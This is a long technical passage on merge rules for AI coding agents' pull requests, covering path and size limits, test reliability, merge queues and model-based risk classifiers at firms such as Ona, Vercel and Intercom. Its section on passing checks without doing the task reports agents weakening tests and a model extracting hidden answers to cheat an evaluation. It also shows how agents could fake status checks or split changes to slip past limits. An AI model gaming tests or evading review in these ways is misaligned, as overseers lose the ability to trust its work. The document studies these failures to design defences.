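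| Who wrote the pull request | Application code without infrastructure | Application code and infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| Agents, AIDev v5 (687 pairs) | 47.2% | 43.1% |
| Agents, MOSAIC-3M (80 pairs) | 42.5% | 56.2% |
| People, MOSAIC-3M (79 pairs) | 21.5% | 19.0% |

In both datasets, around half of the agents' mixed changes merged with no recorded review, typically within about half an hour. The effect of adding infrastructure is much less clear. Unreviewed merges became slightly less common in AIDev and more common in MOSAIC-3M, where the difference is 11 pull requests out of 80 and narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. There is stronger evidence that agents' changes get less review in general. Among outside contributors who cannot merge code, 82.7% of human pull requests were reviewed, compared with 63.6% of agents' pull requests.

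The data exclude many large changes. GitHub's interface did not supply file lists for many big pull requests, which removed 94.5% of Claude Code's work from the AIDev sample. The matching procedure then dropped about a third of the mixed changes because they were too large to pair. The paper gives the number of mixed agent changes for MOSAIC-3M as 117 in one place and 121 in another. The agents date from mid-2025 and are much weaker than current ones.

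An unreviewed merge in this study also differs from an automatic merge under written criteria, because the developer who directed the agent may have read the code carefully and merged it without leaving a comment. Soualhi and Suleiman measured how often changes were merged without review, but not whether those changes caused more failures. They recommend that projects require human approval and disable automatic merging for any pull request that touches sensitive infrastructure directories. This is a sensible use of a path rule, since those directories are few and their names are fairly standard.

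In the study's AIDev data, 2,482 of the agents' pull requests (about 11% of the whole sample) were maintenance changes that edited a `README.md` file. A team that protected its documentation by sending every README edit to a person would therefore add noticeably to its reviewers' work.

### What line and file counts measure

A size limit applies wherever a change is made, so it can catch a large edit in an area that nobody thought to list. The line count comes from a program that compares the old and new versions of each file and reports the added and removed lines. *Developer Belief vs. Reality*, a study of how large code changes tend to be, describes this count as an approximation of the work that went into a change. The amount of work is only loosely related to how dangerous the change is.

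Ona approves a pull request automatically only if its additions and deletions total fewer than 1,000 lines, though Stark notes that a person still presses merge. An edited line usually counts as both a deletion and an addition, so the limit allows a new file of 999 lines but a rewrite of only 499 existing lines. Vercel counts files instead, and sends every pull request with 100 or more to a person. Intercom, which makes customer-service software, has an AI reviewer that refuses to approve large pull requests and requires the author to split them up. Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests* gives no numerical limit, and the reviewer also considers whether a change is too complex or too broad.

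The limits at Ona and Vercel can give opposite answers:

| Change | Lines, additions plus deletions | Files | Ona's limit | Vercel's limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct one line | 2 | 1 | Within | Within |
| Rename a function used once in each of 120 files | 240 | 120 | Within | Over |
| Rewrite 600 lines of one file | 1,200 | 1 | Over | Within |
| Add a new module in one file | 900 | 1 | Within | Within |

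A change within the limit meets only this one condition, and both companies also have an AI model assess the change. The line limit blocks the rewrite, which needs careful review. The file limit blocks the rename, which is tedious but simple, though it can still be useful where many teams share a codebase, because a change to 120 files may affect people who don't know about it.

By default, GitHub Agentic Workflows limits changes to 100 files and 1,024 kilobytes, which is roughly 26,000 lines at 40 characters a line. No one could review that much code properly, so the size limit is more useful for stopping a runaway agent than for measuring risk.

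Line counts also don't show what kind of edit was made. *An empirical study of token based micro commits* gives the example of two one-line changes, one that corrects an on-screen message and one that changes a function call and adds a new parameter. Only the second alters how the program works. A simple edit can also change many lines. *Understanding Code Change with Micro-Changes* (2024) shows a change in HikariCP, a Java library for database connections, in which nearly 40 changed lines came from reversing one condition and moving a block of code.

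### Evidence that larger changes fail more often

The classic figures come from *Towards Understanding Software Evolution*, in which Purushothaman and Perry studied about a decade of records for part of the software in 5ESS, a telephone switch. That part had nearly 2 million lines of code, and they analysed 72,258 records, each covering the changes to one file for one request. They began with an industry expert's claim that half of all one-line changes are wrong. They published a journal version, *Toward understanding the rhetoric of small source code changes*, in 2005.

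They counted a change as faulty if a later bug fix altered the same lines. Fewer than 4% of one-line changes were faulty, with a rate of about 2% for inserted lines and nearly 5% for modified lines. They found no credible evidence that deleting fewer than ten lines caused errors. Close to 50% of changes of more than 500 lines were faulty.

This supports some kind of size limit, but Ona's is generous. Purushothaman and Perry counted an edited line once, whereas Ona counts it twice, so a change that edits 499 lines of one file is just within Ona's limit. Half of the changes around that size in the telephone software proved faulty. Ona's limit would also have excluded few of that project's changes, since about 95% of them affected fewer than 50 lines.

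The figures don't apply directly to AI-written code, because people wrote the telephone software in C and inspected each other's work. The method also misses errors that appeared outside the changed lines, and it wrongly counts a change as faulty if the later fix dealt with an older fault. Agents may also make different mistakes. A person gets tired during a long mechanical edit, while an agent may write 800 tidy lines based on one wrong assumption.

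*RippleGUItester* (2026) reports more recent data from the Firefox browser. Of 97,347 changes merged between May 2019 and January 2025, 11,910 (12.2%) introduced a new bug despite passing tests and code review. The true share is probably higher, because some bugs are never found or traced to their source. These data show that faulty changes are common even when people review the code, but they cover changes of all sizes, so they don't test a size limit.

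Other measures may predict faults better than the size of a single change. Purushothaman and Perry cite earlier work on the same telephone software which found that the number of past changes to a module predicted its faults better than its length did. They also summarise a study by Mockus and Weiss, which found that the chance of failure rose with the number of lines added and subsystems touched. *Faults in Linux 2.6* (2014) reports that faults in the Linux kernel were more common in frequently modified files and in longer functions. A checklist could include any of these measures, because ordinary code can compute them from the project's history.

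### Small changes that do harm and large ones that don't

Small changes can also introduce bugs, even though large ones fail more often. *Dissection of a Bug Dataset* (2018) examined 395 fixes for real bugs in the Defects4J collection. Half of the fixes added no more than two lines, and the largest involved 54. Undoing any of them would bring its bug back, and every one of those changes would be far below Ona's limit.

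Intercom reports that its AI reviewer rejected a one-line text change during a test on the company's past pull requests. The engineers assumed the reviewer was wrong, but the new text contradicted a validation rule elsewhere in the codebase. Limits on lines, files or file types would not have stopped this change.

The network company Cloudflare had its worst outage since 2019 after a change to database permissions. Cloudflare (2025) explains that a database query ran every five minutes to produce a file that the company's bot-detection software reads. The query did not specify a database. On 18 November 2025, engineers gave users access to information about a second database, and the query began to return duplicate rows. The file grew past a limit of 200 entries, and software that routes traffic across Cloudflare's network crashed. Errors started at 11:28, and core traffic was largely back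 to normal by 14:30.

Cloudflare doesn't give the size of the permission change, but a size limit would not have helped, because the faults were in code that the engineers didn't edit. The query had always depended on having access to only one database, and the routing software had never been able to handle an oversized file. A reviewer who saw only the changed lines could easily have approved the change. Path rules would not have covered the file either, since software generated and distributed it automatically. Cloudflare has since decided to check its generated configuration files as strictly as it checks user input.

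Large changes can also carry almost no risk. Reformatting a codebase may alter 50,000 lines without changing what the program does. GitHub's documentation mentions jobs that regenerate about 250 files of API descriptions at a time, and advises teams to raise the file limit for them. Vercel's rule would require a person to approve each of these pull requests, even though reviewers are unlikely to read all the generated files.

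A better condition for such changes is proof that they are mechanical. WordPress VIP approves PHP changes that affect only spacing or comments, whatever their length. For a rename, the checker could run the renaming program on the main codebase and compare the result with the pull request, character by character. If the two are identical, the size of the change no longer matters. The condition for spacing and comments still carries some risk, because a comment can mislead an agent that reads it later.

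### Splitting large changes

Size limits also influence how people and agents write changes. Stark reports that engineers at Ona moved towards smaller, more focused pull requests once large ones had to wait for a person. Intercom's engineers want this effect because small changes are easier to review, test and roll back. Public Object (2023), a developer's blog, suggests a limit of about 100 lines, not counting tests. Its author finds that he can no longer connect the edits to their purpose in larger pull requests.

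Splitting a large change into smaller ones doesn't by itself remove errors. If 3% of one-line changes are faulty, which is consistent with Purushothaman and Perry's figures, then 500 of them would contain about 15 faulty ones, whereas a single change of more than 500 lines had roughly an even chance of containing at least one error. The comparison is rough, because a large change with several errors counts only once. But it suggests that splitting helps because each part is checked better, and that it helps less if the parts merge without anyone reading them.

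A dangerous change can also pass in pieces. Suppose an agent replaces the code that calculates invoices, and the whole change comes to 1,800 lines. A limit of 1,000 would send it to a person. The agent instead opens four pull requests:

1. It adds the new calculation, which nothing uses yet (700 lines).
2. It adds tests for the new calculation (400 lines).
3. It switches 80 pages from the old calculation to the new one (640 lines).
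4. It deletes the old calculation (60 lines).

All four pull requests are within the line limit, and none reaches 100 files. But the new code calculates tax before subtracting discounts, and the old code did it afterwards. The mistake looks harmless in the first pull request because that one doesn't affect customers. The tests in the second contain the same mistake, so they pass. The third seems only to replace one function call with another, but it causes customers to start receiving wrong invoices. Someone who read the old and new calculations together would have had a fair chance of noticing the difference.

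Splitting a change can also make it harder to undo. Once the fourth pull request has merged, reverting only the third would bring back calls to a function that no longer exists. The team would have to revert the fourth first, then the third.

One remedy is to apply the limit to a running total, such as all the lines an agent has changed in the past week. The first pull request then passes with 700 lines, but the second brings the total to 1,100 and goes to a person, as do the two after it. However, unrelated work counts too, so an agent that makes 20 separate fixes of 50 lines reaches 1,000 even if every fix is trivial. Counting only changes from the same task would avoid this, provided the agent can't evade the count by opening a new task for each part. Meta takes a simpler approach for some automated sources and caps how much they can land in a day.

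A team could also concentrate its review on the change that first puts new code into use. In the example, this is the third pull request, and its reviewer should also see the first. The other three could merge automatically with little risk, provided that the fourth waits until the new invoices have proved correct. A fixed checklist can't easily identify the third pull request, because its paths and line counts look much like those of a routine edit.

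## What passing automated checks does and does not show

File paths and line counts don't show whether the new code works, so most merge rules also require the automated checks to pass. In a typical fixed checklist, this is the only condition that involves running the code. How much passing them proves depends on what the checks examine and whether they ran on the code that will be merged.

### A wrong change that passes

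An online shop charges 5 euros for delivery but delivers orders of 40 euros or more free of charge. Someone asks an agent to raise the limit, so that delivery is free for orders of 50 euros or more. The agent writes:

```python
def delivery_fee(order_total: float) -> float:
    if order_total > 50:
        return 0.0
    return 5.0
```

The shop already has two tests for this function:

```python
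assert delivery_fee(20) == 5
assert delivery_fee(80) == 0
```

The comparison should be `>=`. As written, a customer whose order comes to exactly 50 euros pays for delivery. Every check still passes:

| Check | What it looks for | What the pass establishes here |
|---|---|---|
| Type checker | Values of the wrong kind | The function takes a number and returns a number |
| Linter | Suspicious or untidy code | The code contains nothing on the linter's list |
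| Security scanner | Known kinds of vulnerability | The code matches no known pattern |
| Tests | Wrong results for chosen inputs | The fee is right for orders of 20 and 80 euros |
| Test coverage | Lines that no test runs | The tests run every line |

The tests would also have passed if the agent had left the limit at 40 or moved it to 70, so they don't show that the agent did what it was asked. Coverage is 100% because each path through the function has a test, but coverage only records that a line ran. It would still be 100% if somebody deleted the expected results from the tests and left the two function calls.

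Type checks have a similar limit. In *Can We Trust Tests To Automate Dependency Updates?*, Hejderup and Gousios (2021) give the example of a library function whose new version returns 1 instead of 0. Programs that use the library still compile, but one of them now takes a different path and produces a different result.

Tests usually confirm that a program does what its developers want, but rarely that it does nothing else. Hejderup and Gousios mention event-stream, a JavaScript library in which a malicious maintainer hid code for stealing bitcoin wallets, which the projects using it did not notice. Security scanners catch some of what tests miss, but mostly problems that somebody has already described. *AI-driven Software Development* (Mandl and Mandl, 2026) cites studies that found that AI-written code contained vulnerabilities and referred to software packages that don't exist. An attacker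 can register the name of such a package and publish harmful code under it.

### How many faults tests catch

Hejderup and Gousios measured how often tests catch small faults like the one in the delivery fee. Their study predates coding agents and concerns library updates like those Dependabot proposes. They selected Java projects on GitHub that displayed a quality badge, which they took as a sign that the developers wrote tests. In the median project of the 521 they analysed, the tests ran 58% of the library functions the project called directly. The figure fell to 21% when they included functions the project reached through other libraries.

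For 262 of the projects, they planted simple faults in the libraries, such as a `>` in place of a `>=`, and ran the tests on each of the resulting 1,122,420 simulated updates. On average, the tests caught 47% of the faults in libraries that a project used directly and 35% of those in libraries it used indirectly. The tests called every function that contained a fault, so poor function coverage can't explain the misses. The tests either didn't reach the faulty line or didn't check a result that the fault would change.

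A much smaller sample of real updates gave similar results. Hejderup and Gousios examined 22 updates that Dependabot proposed in April 2020 and judged four of them unsafe. The projects' tests failed to catch three of those four. The researchers' own tool, which traces whether changed library code can affect the project, flagged all four, but it also flagged six safe updates that the tests had correctly passed.

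Projects varied widely around these averages. In a quarter of them, the tests caught at least 80% of the faults in directly used libraries. A team can measure how well its own tests detect faults by planting some in its code and counting how many the tests catch. The share caught is a much better basis for trusting a passing result than a coverage figure.

Planted faults are simpler than many real mistakes, and library updates are not AI-written changes. In March, METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, addressed both problems by asking whether maintainers would accept AI-written patches that had passed the tests. The patches came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that uses open-source projects' tests to check whether models have fixed real issues in those projects. Four maintainers of the Python projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 patches that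 five models had written for 95 issues. METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged, and didn't tell the maintainers which were which.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, even though all of them had previously been merged. A single reviewer's verdict is therefore quite noisy, and METR reports the models' results relative to that 68%. After this adjustment, maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Before the adjustment, they rejected between half and two-thirds, depending on the model, according to the trade publication LeadDev.

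Some of the rejections were about style, which matters little for the safety of a merge. Others were for patches that did not fix the issue or broke other code, and the news site The Decoder reports many of these. The human fixes for the same issues changed about 17 lines on average, so the patches were probably not large, and size limits like those at Ona and Vercel would have stopped few of them.

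The study probably overstates the problem for a current team. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, and the newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. METR does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. However, the maintainers were told to overlook missing tests, which made it easier for a patch to pass.

METR also had maintainers review 31 patches that had failed the tests, for 27 issues. The tests had rejected a valid patch for only one issue. The sample is small, and people had already screened the benchmark for tests that reject valid fixes. Still, failing the tests was much stronger evidence that a patch was bad than passing them was that it was good. This supports using tests to block changes that other conditions would allow, as Bob's checklist does.

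### When one model writes the code and the tests

The models in METR's study did not write the tests used to evaluate their code. Coding agents often write the tests for their own code, and an agent that misunderstands a task can put the same misunderstanding into both.

If the agent in the delivery example believes that an order of exactly 50 euros should still pay, it may add this test:

```python
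assert delivery_fee(50) == 5
```

The pull request now looks more carefully tested because it covers the exact limit, but the new test makes the mistake harder to remove. When somebody corrects the comparison, the test fails, and an agent that has to make the checks pass again may put the mistake back.

Suppose an agent misreads one request in 20. If a second author writes the tests and misreads requests equally often, and independently, both will misread the same request about once in 400, and even then they may misread it differently. If the agent writes both the code and the tests, nearly every misreading affects both, and the rate stays close to one in 20. Using a second model to write the tests would fall somewhere in between, because models trained on similar data make some of the same mistakes. An ambiguous request can also mislead any number of authors.

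Separate tests help most when their author works from the request and hasn't seen the code. Someone who reads the code first is likely to write tests that confirm what it does, including its mistakes. Hiding the tests from the agent also prevents it from fitting its code to the test inputs. Stricter tests matter too. In EvalPlus, a study cited by Mandl and Mandl, they exposed errors that standard coding benchmarks had missed, which showed that the benchmarks overstated how often models wrote correct programs.

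Writing and maintaining separate tests for each small change would take longer than reviewing the change. A team could instead keep a fixed set of hidden tests for its most important functions, such as login and checkout, and run them on every pull request before it merges. The tests would have to be in a repository that the agent can't read. The agent should also get few details about failures, since it can learn something about the tests from each one.

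### Passing the checks without doing the task

An agent can also make the checks pass without doing the work they are meant to confirm. It may loosen or delete a failing test, or write code that works only for the inputs in the tests. This can happen whenever passing the checks is easier than solving the problem.

METR (2026) ran into this difficulty in June when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, with length measured by how long a skilled person takes. It counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often with GPT-5.6 Sol than with any other public model it had evaluated in the same setup.

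The estimate depended heavily on how METR scored those attempts:

| How METR scored detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these figures robust. But all three came from the same set of attempts, and the highest is at least 23 times the lowest. A merge rule that requires only passing checks uses the same scoring as the last row, because it accepts a pass however the agent obtained it.

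The results don't show how often agents cheat in everyday work. Some of METR's tasks were much longer than a typical low-risk change, and METR believes that the wording of prompts and instructions affects how often models cheat. It also worked under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI to approve the post, though METR says this did not change its conclusions. METR warns that future models might become better at avoiding detection, so a lower measured rate in a later model would not prove that it cheats less.

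One defence against weakened tests is to run the main codebase's existing tests on the new code, as well as the tests in the pull request. If an old test fails and the edited version passes, a person should look at the change. This rule would sometimes stop a harmless pull request, because a deliberate change in behaviour often requires a change to a test. New tests could still merge automatically. Bob's checklist allows any edit to a test file. Running the old tests doesn't catch code that fits only the visible tests, but hidden tests can.

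### Checks that did not run

A check can also appear green without having examined anything. GitHub's *Troubleshooting required status checks* lists three results that satisfy a required check: success, skipped and neutral. What happens to a skipped check depends on why it didn't run:

| Why the check did not run | What GitHub shows | Effect on the merge |
|---|---|---|
| The workflow covers only certain files, and none of them changed | Pending | Blocks it |
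| A condition in the job told it not to run | Success | Allows it |
| An earlier job that it depends on failed | Skipped | May allow it |

In the third case, a team builds the program in one job and tests it in another, as many teams do. If the build fails, GitHub skips the tests. If only the test job is a required check, the pull request may then be able to merge even though the program doesn't build. GitHub advises teams to make the required job run whatever the result of earlier jobs. CircleCI, another provider of automated checks, had planned to report skipped jobs to GitHub as successful but decided to report nothing, according to its *Status Checks for Skipped Jobs in GitHub App Integration*. A required check then stays unmet until the job has run.

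A green result may not come from the tool its name suggests. GitHub's *Status checks* explains that anyone with write access to a repository can set the state of any status check. An agent with write access can therefore do so too. A team can prevent such a result from counting by accepting a required check only from a specific app.

Some AI reviewers deliberately never block a merge. Anthropic's review tool leaves comments on a pull request and also appears in GitHub's list of checks. According to Anthropic's *Code Review*, this check always ends as neutral, so the same result can mean any of the following:

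- The review found no problems.
- The review found a bug that the author should fix before merging.
- The review stopped because of an internal error.
- The review ran out of time.

A rule that counts neutral as green, as Bob's does, would treat them alike. Anthropic doesn't present the check as a safeguard, and it tells teams that want a safeguard to read the number of findings from the check's output. A script can then block the merge if the check reports at least one serious finding or if the number is missing. Qodex, which sells a similar reviewer, also returns a neutral result by default, but teams can set it to count serious findings as a failure.

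Sometimes a check produces no result. GitHub's availability report for April (2026) describes a fault on 20 April that stopped two automatic analyses, one for security and one for code quality, from starting on newly opened pull requests for over four and a half hours. A merge rule would have held those pull requests back only if it named both analyses and waited for each to succeed.

When every required check is listed by name, one outdated name can block every merge. Bernstein, a software project that works with several coding agents, divides its tests among many jobs whose names change over time. Bernstein's *Merge-gate stack* therefore recommends requiring only one summary job, which collects the other jobs' results and decides which jobs may be skipped. The list inside the summary job must also be kept complete, because any check missing from it can fail without stopping a merge.

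### Results from another version of the code

A check may have run properly on code that has since changed. GitHub prevents the simplest form of this problem for required checks, which must pass on the latest commit, the most recent saved version of the pull request. Other results can be older. For example, a team can set Anthropic's tool to review each pull request only once, when it opens. If an agent adds code after a clean review, that code may then merge without being reviewed. Bob's checker may have the same gap.

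GitHub turns off automatic merging when someone without write access adds changes, but it can stay on while an agent with write access keeps adding them. The required checks run again on the new changes, but a one-time AI review does not.

The main codebase can change after a pull request passes its checks. Suppose one agent renames the function `delivery_fee` to `shipping_fee` and updates every place that uses it. At the same time, another agent adds a gift-card page that calls `delivery_fee`. The two pull requests edit different files, so they don't conflict, and the checks pass on both. Once both have merged, the gift-card page calls a function that no longer exists.

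This becomes more likely as agents open more pull requests at once. In the Bernstein project, a rapid series of automatic merges broke the main codebase. Six pull requests were in progress, and each new run of the checks cancelled others. The only passing results were for versions that never merged. Automatic merges then continued on top of the broken code. The project has since added a check that stops new merges while the main codebase is failing.

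A team can require every pull request to include the latest code from the main branch before it merges. But as GitHub explains, each merge then makes all the other waiting pull requests out of date. If ten are ready and their authors update them after every merge, the checks run nine more times after the first merge, eight after the second, and so on, a total of 45 extra runs.

### How a merge queue retests the combined code

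A merge queue does this work automatically. It tests each pull request together with the latest main codebase and everything ahead of it in the queue. With ten pull requests that all pass, this takes ten extra runs, and several can run at the same time. GitHub's *Managing a merge queue* describes the procedure, which would deal with the renamed function as follows:

1. The first pull request, with the new function name, joins the queue. GitHub creates a temporary branch, a separate copy of the code, that contains the latest main codebase and the first pull request. The required checks start on this copy.
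2. The second pull request, with the gift-card page, joins the queue. GitHub creates another temporary branch with the main codebase and both pull requests, and the checks start there too.
3. The checks pass on the first branch. They fail on the second, because the gift-card page calls `delivery_fee`.
4. GitHub merges the first pull request. It removes the second from the queue and records the reason on its page.
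5. The agent changes the call to `shipping_fee`. The second pull request passes its checks and joins the queue again.

If the first pull request had failed instead, GitHub would have removed it and built a new branch with only the main codebase and the gift-card page. The page would then have passed, because the old function would still exist.

The same procedure deals with outdated results. If a pull request passed its checks on Monday and joins the queue on Thursday, GitHub tests it again with Thursday's main codebase. The pull request cannot merge on Monday's results alone.

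A merge queue repeats only the checks that a team has set up for it. Teams that use GitHub Actions have to add the queue as a separate trigger for each workflow, or the queue waits for a result that never arrives. An AI review that runs only when an agent updates the pull request does not examine the combined code. The queue also relies on the same tests, so two changes that together produce a wrong price will still merge if no test checks that price.

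One GitHub setting lets a pull request merge even though its own checks failed, provided that a later one in the same group passed with both changes included. GitHub offers this for tests that sometimes fail when nothing is wrong, but a real fault can also cause intermittent failures. If a fault makes a test fail 60% of the time, an agent that may run the test up to four times has an 87% chance of getting at least one pass. Teams that merge without a reviewer should require every pull request to pass and limit how often an agent can repeat a failed check.

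On 23 April 2026, a fault in GitHub's merge queue undid earlier changes when the queue merged several pull requests as a group. GitHub (2026) counted 2,092 affected pull requests in 658 repositories, all of which used the "squash" method, which combines a pull request's commits into one. The fault lasted over four and a half hours, according to GitHub's *Incident with Pull Requests* (2026). GitHub lost no commits, but it could not safely repair every repository automatically.

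Rerunning the tests after each merge might not have revealed the damage, because if the queue undid a change together with its tests, the remaining tests could all pass. A more reliable safeguard is to compare the files in the main codebase after the merge with the files that passed in the queue. Ordinary code can do this exactly, and any difference means the checks were not run on the code that was merged.

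## Letting a model judge the risk

Fixed conditions can check which files a change touches, how large it is and whether its tests passed, but detecting that a one-line edit lets more people see a customer's invoices requires understanding the code. Several companies have a language model read the code, and they differ in how much they let it decide. Ona's model applies six written criteria, Vercel's assigns a risk class, and Intercom's decides whether the change is good enough to approve.

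### Ona's written criteria

Ona's policy counts a pull request as low-risk only if it meets all six criteria. An AI agent evaluates them, reviews the code and posts a comment with its reasoning on each one. If a criterion fails, or the agent notices anything else that a person should see, the pull request goes to a human reviewer. Stark calls the criteria objective, but ordinary code could decide only some of them:

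| Criterion | Could ordinary code decide it? |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 1,000 changed lines | Yes, by counting |
| No changes to protobuf files, which define the messages that programs exchange | Yes, from the file extension |
| No database migrations, which change how the program stores its data | Yes, if the team keeps them in known directories |
| No changes to infrastructure or CI configuration | Mostly, from file paths |
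| No changes to authentication or authorisation logic | No |
| No changes to audit logging or monitoring | No |

Authentication establishes who a user is, and authorisation determines what that user may do. A path rule can protect the login code if it is all in one directory, but authorisation checks are often scattered through a program. An online shop might have this function among its code for orders:

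```python
def can_refund(user, order):
    return user.is_manager or order.total < 100
```

If an agent raises the refund limit from 100 to 1,000, ordinary staff can refund much larger orders. A check of the file path and line count would miss the risk, but a model that reads the function can recognise a permission rule. Audit logging, which records who did what, is also hard to protect by path, because a program can write to its log from almost anywhere and deleting one of those lines looks like tidying up.

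Two careful readers could still disagree about whether the refund limit is authorisation logic or a business setting. The policy's wording doesn't resolve this, so in practice the model decides. Adding borderline examples to the policy would leave less to the model's discretion.

Stark describes the agent as evaluating all six criteria, including the line count. It would be safer to have ordinary code check the first four, which it can do almost exactly and at no cost, and to ask the model only about the other two. Then a mistake by the model couldn't let a database migration through.

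Ona doesn't allow engineers to classify their own changes, because anyone who wants to merge quickly has an incentive to call a change low-risk. Honest authors can also misclassify a change, since they won't declare that the refund limit is a permission rule if they haven't noticed it. A coding agent can make the same mistake when it summarises its own work. Ona's reviewing agent has an isolated environment and context, so it doesn't share the conversation in which another agent wrote the code.

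### Vercel's classifier

Vercel's model has no checklist to work through and simply rates each pull request HIGH or LOW. HIGH covers changes to authentication, payments, data integrity, security and infrastructure. LOW covers the user interface, styling, tests, documentation, refactors (which reorganise code without changing what it does) and new features that are still switched off. The answer has four fields, always in this order:

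1. `evidenceQuotes` contains lines copied from the change.
2. `rationale` gives the reason for the rating.
3. `changes` describes what changed in each file.
4. `riskLevel` is HIGH or LOW.

The order matters because each word a language model writes depends on the words before it. With the risk level last, the quotations and reasoning can influence it, whereas a model that had to give the level first would choose one and then write a justification for it. Vercel's engineers want the rating to be based on the code rather than the title.

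But a model's reasons don't always support its verdict. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) examined the explanations that models gave when judging whether code met its requirements. Some contradicted the verdict, and others were too vague to justify it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, gave 60 such explanations on one benchmark, and 89 when a longer prompt also asked it to repair the code.

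A script can at least confirm that each quotation appears in the change. *VeeReview* (Dautovi and Wu, 2026) describes a tool with a similar check. The tool uses a model to judge whether a pull request contains evidence of testing, and marks the claim "unverified" if the model cites files that aren't in the pull request. Dautovi and Wu note that this check shows only that the evidence exists, not that it is adequate.

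Vercel's fixed rules on file counts and code owners override the model. Each assessment costs about 5.4 cents and the total is about $51 a week, which works out to roughly 940 assessments. The repository has a little over 400 pull requests a week, so the model presumably runs again when an author updates a pull request.

If the model fails or returns an invalid answer, the pull request goes to normal human review. Vercel's engineers call this "fail-open", though the term usually means that a failure lets things through. Restricting the answer to two valid risk levels makes many faults easy to detect, but format checks can't detect a LOW that should have been HIGH. When Dautovi and Wu tried a smaller model before restricting its answers this way, it returned made-up categories, and their tool recorded "not applicable" throughout instead of reporting an error.

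### When the model finds no evidence of risk

Vercel's engineers tune the classifier to err on the side of HIGH, but it returns LOW whenever it finds no evidence of risk in the code. If a dangerous change contains a suspicious line, even weak evidence can lead to a HIGH rating. The two policies conflict when the danger is something missing from the code. For example, the earlier report page that skipped the tenant check could consist entirely of ordinary lines, and the model can't quote a missing check as evidence, so it could rate the change LOW.

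Some changes are also on neither list of categories. A new schedule for reminder emails, for example, gets the default of LOW unless the model connects it with one of the dangerous subjects. Refactors are on the low-risk list, although a reviewer would want to confirm that the code still does the same thing. In the earlier invoice example, the pull request that switched 80 pages to a faulty calculation would have looked like a refactor. A feature that is switched off does no harm, but if the team can later switch it on from a control panel, there may be no pull request to assess then.

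Vercel could reverse the default so that the model rates a change LOW only when the evidence shows that it belongs to a named low-risk category. Like an allowlist, this would send unfamiliar changes to a person. The model would also rate more low-risk changes HIGH, and probably far fewer changes would merge automatically.

GitLab's *MR Risk Assessment for Duo Code Review* proposes giving each change one of four risk levels and reporting the model's confidence separately. A team could then treat an uncertain "low" rating as "high", though under GitLab's proposal a different project would route changes to reviewers. The confidence value would help only if the model tended to be less confident when it was wrong, which the team would have to test on past changes.

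### How many security changes could pass

According to Vercel, the classifier rates 93% of data-integrity changes and 92% of security changes as HIGH, but only 0.2% of styling changes and 0.4% of documentation changes. It therefore rarely sends the most harmless changes to a person.

A rate of 92% means 8 in every 100 security changes are classed as LOW. Vercel doesn't publish the number of security changes, so the table assumes three weekly totals. The last column also assumes code-owner rules would stop three-quarters of the misclassified changes.

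| Security changes per week | Classed LOW per week | Classed LOW per year | Left after code-owner rules, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.4 | 21 | 5 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 42 | 10 |
| 25 | 2 | 104 | 26 |

Code owners may catch fewer of the model's misses than assumed. Teams tend to assign owners to obvious places, such as the login directory, where a model is also likely to recognise a security change. The changes it misses may mostly be scattered permission checks, like the refund limit, in files without a designated owner.

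Some of the 8 in 100 may be harmless, however. A correction to the wording of a login error message could count as a security change in Vercel's figures and still deserve a LOW rating. Engineers also choose to review many low-risk pull requests, so a misclassified change doesn't always merge without review.

The 92% figure is uncertain. If it came from 46 correct ratings out of 50, for example, the 95% confidence interval would run from 81% to 97%, or 3 to 19 misses per 100. Vercel's engineers also revised the prompt for about three weeks until it met their accuracy targets. If they measured accuracy on the same pull requests they used to improve the prompt, the classifier will probably do somewhat worse on new ones.

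### Rules drawn from past incidents

Vercel's high-risk categories would worry almost any company, while the online retailer Zalando wrote rules specific to its own software, configuration files and deployment settings. Its engineers based the rules on an analysis of the company's production incidents and their usual causes. *Agentic Engineering at Zalando* (Ocytko, 2026) describes the tool that applies these rules, which rates each new pull request as low, medium or high risk and approves the low-risk ones, 33% of the total.

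A typo that breaks the configuration is high-risk, and Ocytko believes this rule would have prevented one past incident. A change that breaks compatibility with older versions is medium-risk, because a second person should check the business reason for it. Changes that affect only documentation are low-risk. Ocytko doesn't say whether a language model, ordinary code or both apply the rules. Ordinary code could find a typo that makes a configuration file unreadable, but noticing that a valid setting has the wrong value may require knowing what the setting controls.

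Incident records show a team what has gone wrong in its own systems, which a general list can't. They contain little about new systems or failures that haven't happened yet, so rules based on them work better alongside general categories than in place of them.

Zalando's engineers have started to shape their changes to get a low rating. They used to put everything into one pull request, but now they add the compatible parts in a low-risk one and remove unused fields later in a medium-risk one. In the invoice example, splitting a change hid the dangerous step among routine ones. Here it separates the dangerous step from the routine ones, and the removal, which could break other programs, still needs a second person.

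### Intercom's reviewing agents

Vercel's classifier and Zalando's tool both assess how much harm a change could do. Intercom's system also checks whether the change is correct, dividing the review among specialised agents. One assesses whether the description explains the problem, and another whether the changed lines do what the description says. Others look for safety problems, faulty logic and known bad patterns. The system also traces a change's effects on code the author didn't edit.

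This is how it found the one-line text change that contradicted a validation rule elsewhere. Intercom doesn't quote the text, but as an invented example, suppose a sign-up page used to ask for a password of at least 12 characters, and the new text asks for at least 8. The code that checks passwords still requires 12, so the page now rejects passwords that follow its own instructions. A person who saw only the changed line might well approve the edit. To find the contradiction, a reviewer has to follow the form to the code that checks it.

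Customer.io describes a more serious case in *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)*. A developer wrote a job to find inactive users, which needed only each user's ID, activity count and last active date. But the object it sent to an outside service, which stores everything it receives, also contained the full user record, including names and email addresses. The types were correct and the tests passed. Customer.io's AI reviewer traced where the data went and referred the change to a person.

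These examples show that a model can find faults that no fixed condition would catch, but they don't show how often it does. Intercom's engineers write that their agent catches this kind of fault "consistently, every time", but a single example can't establish that.

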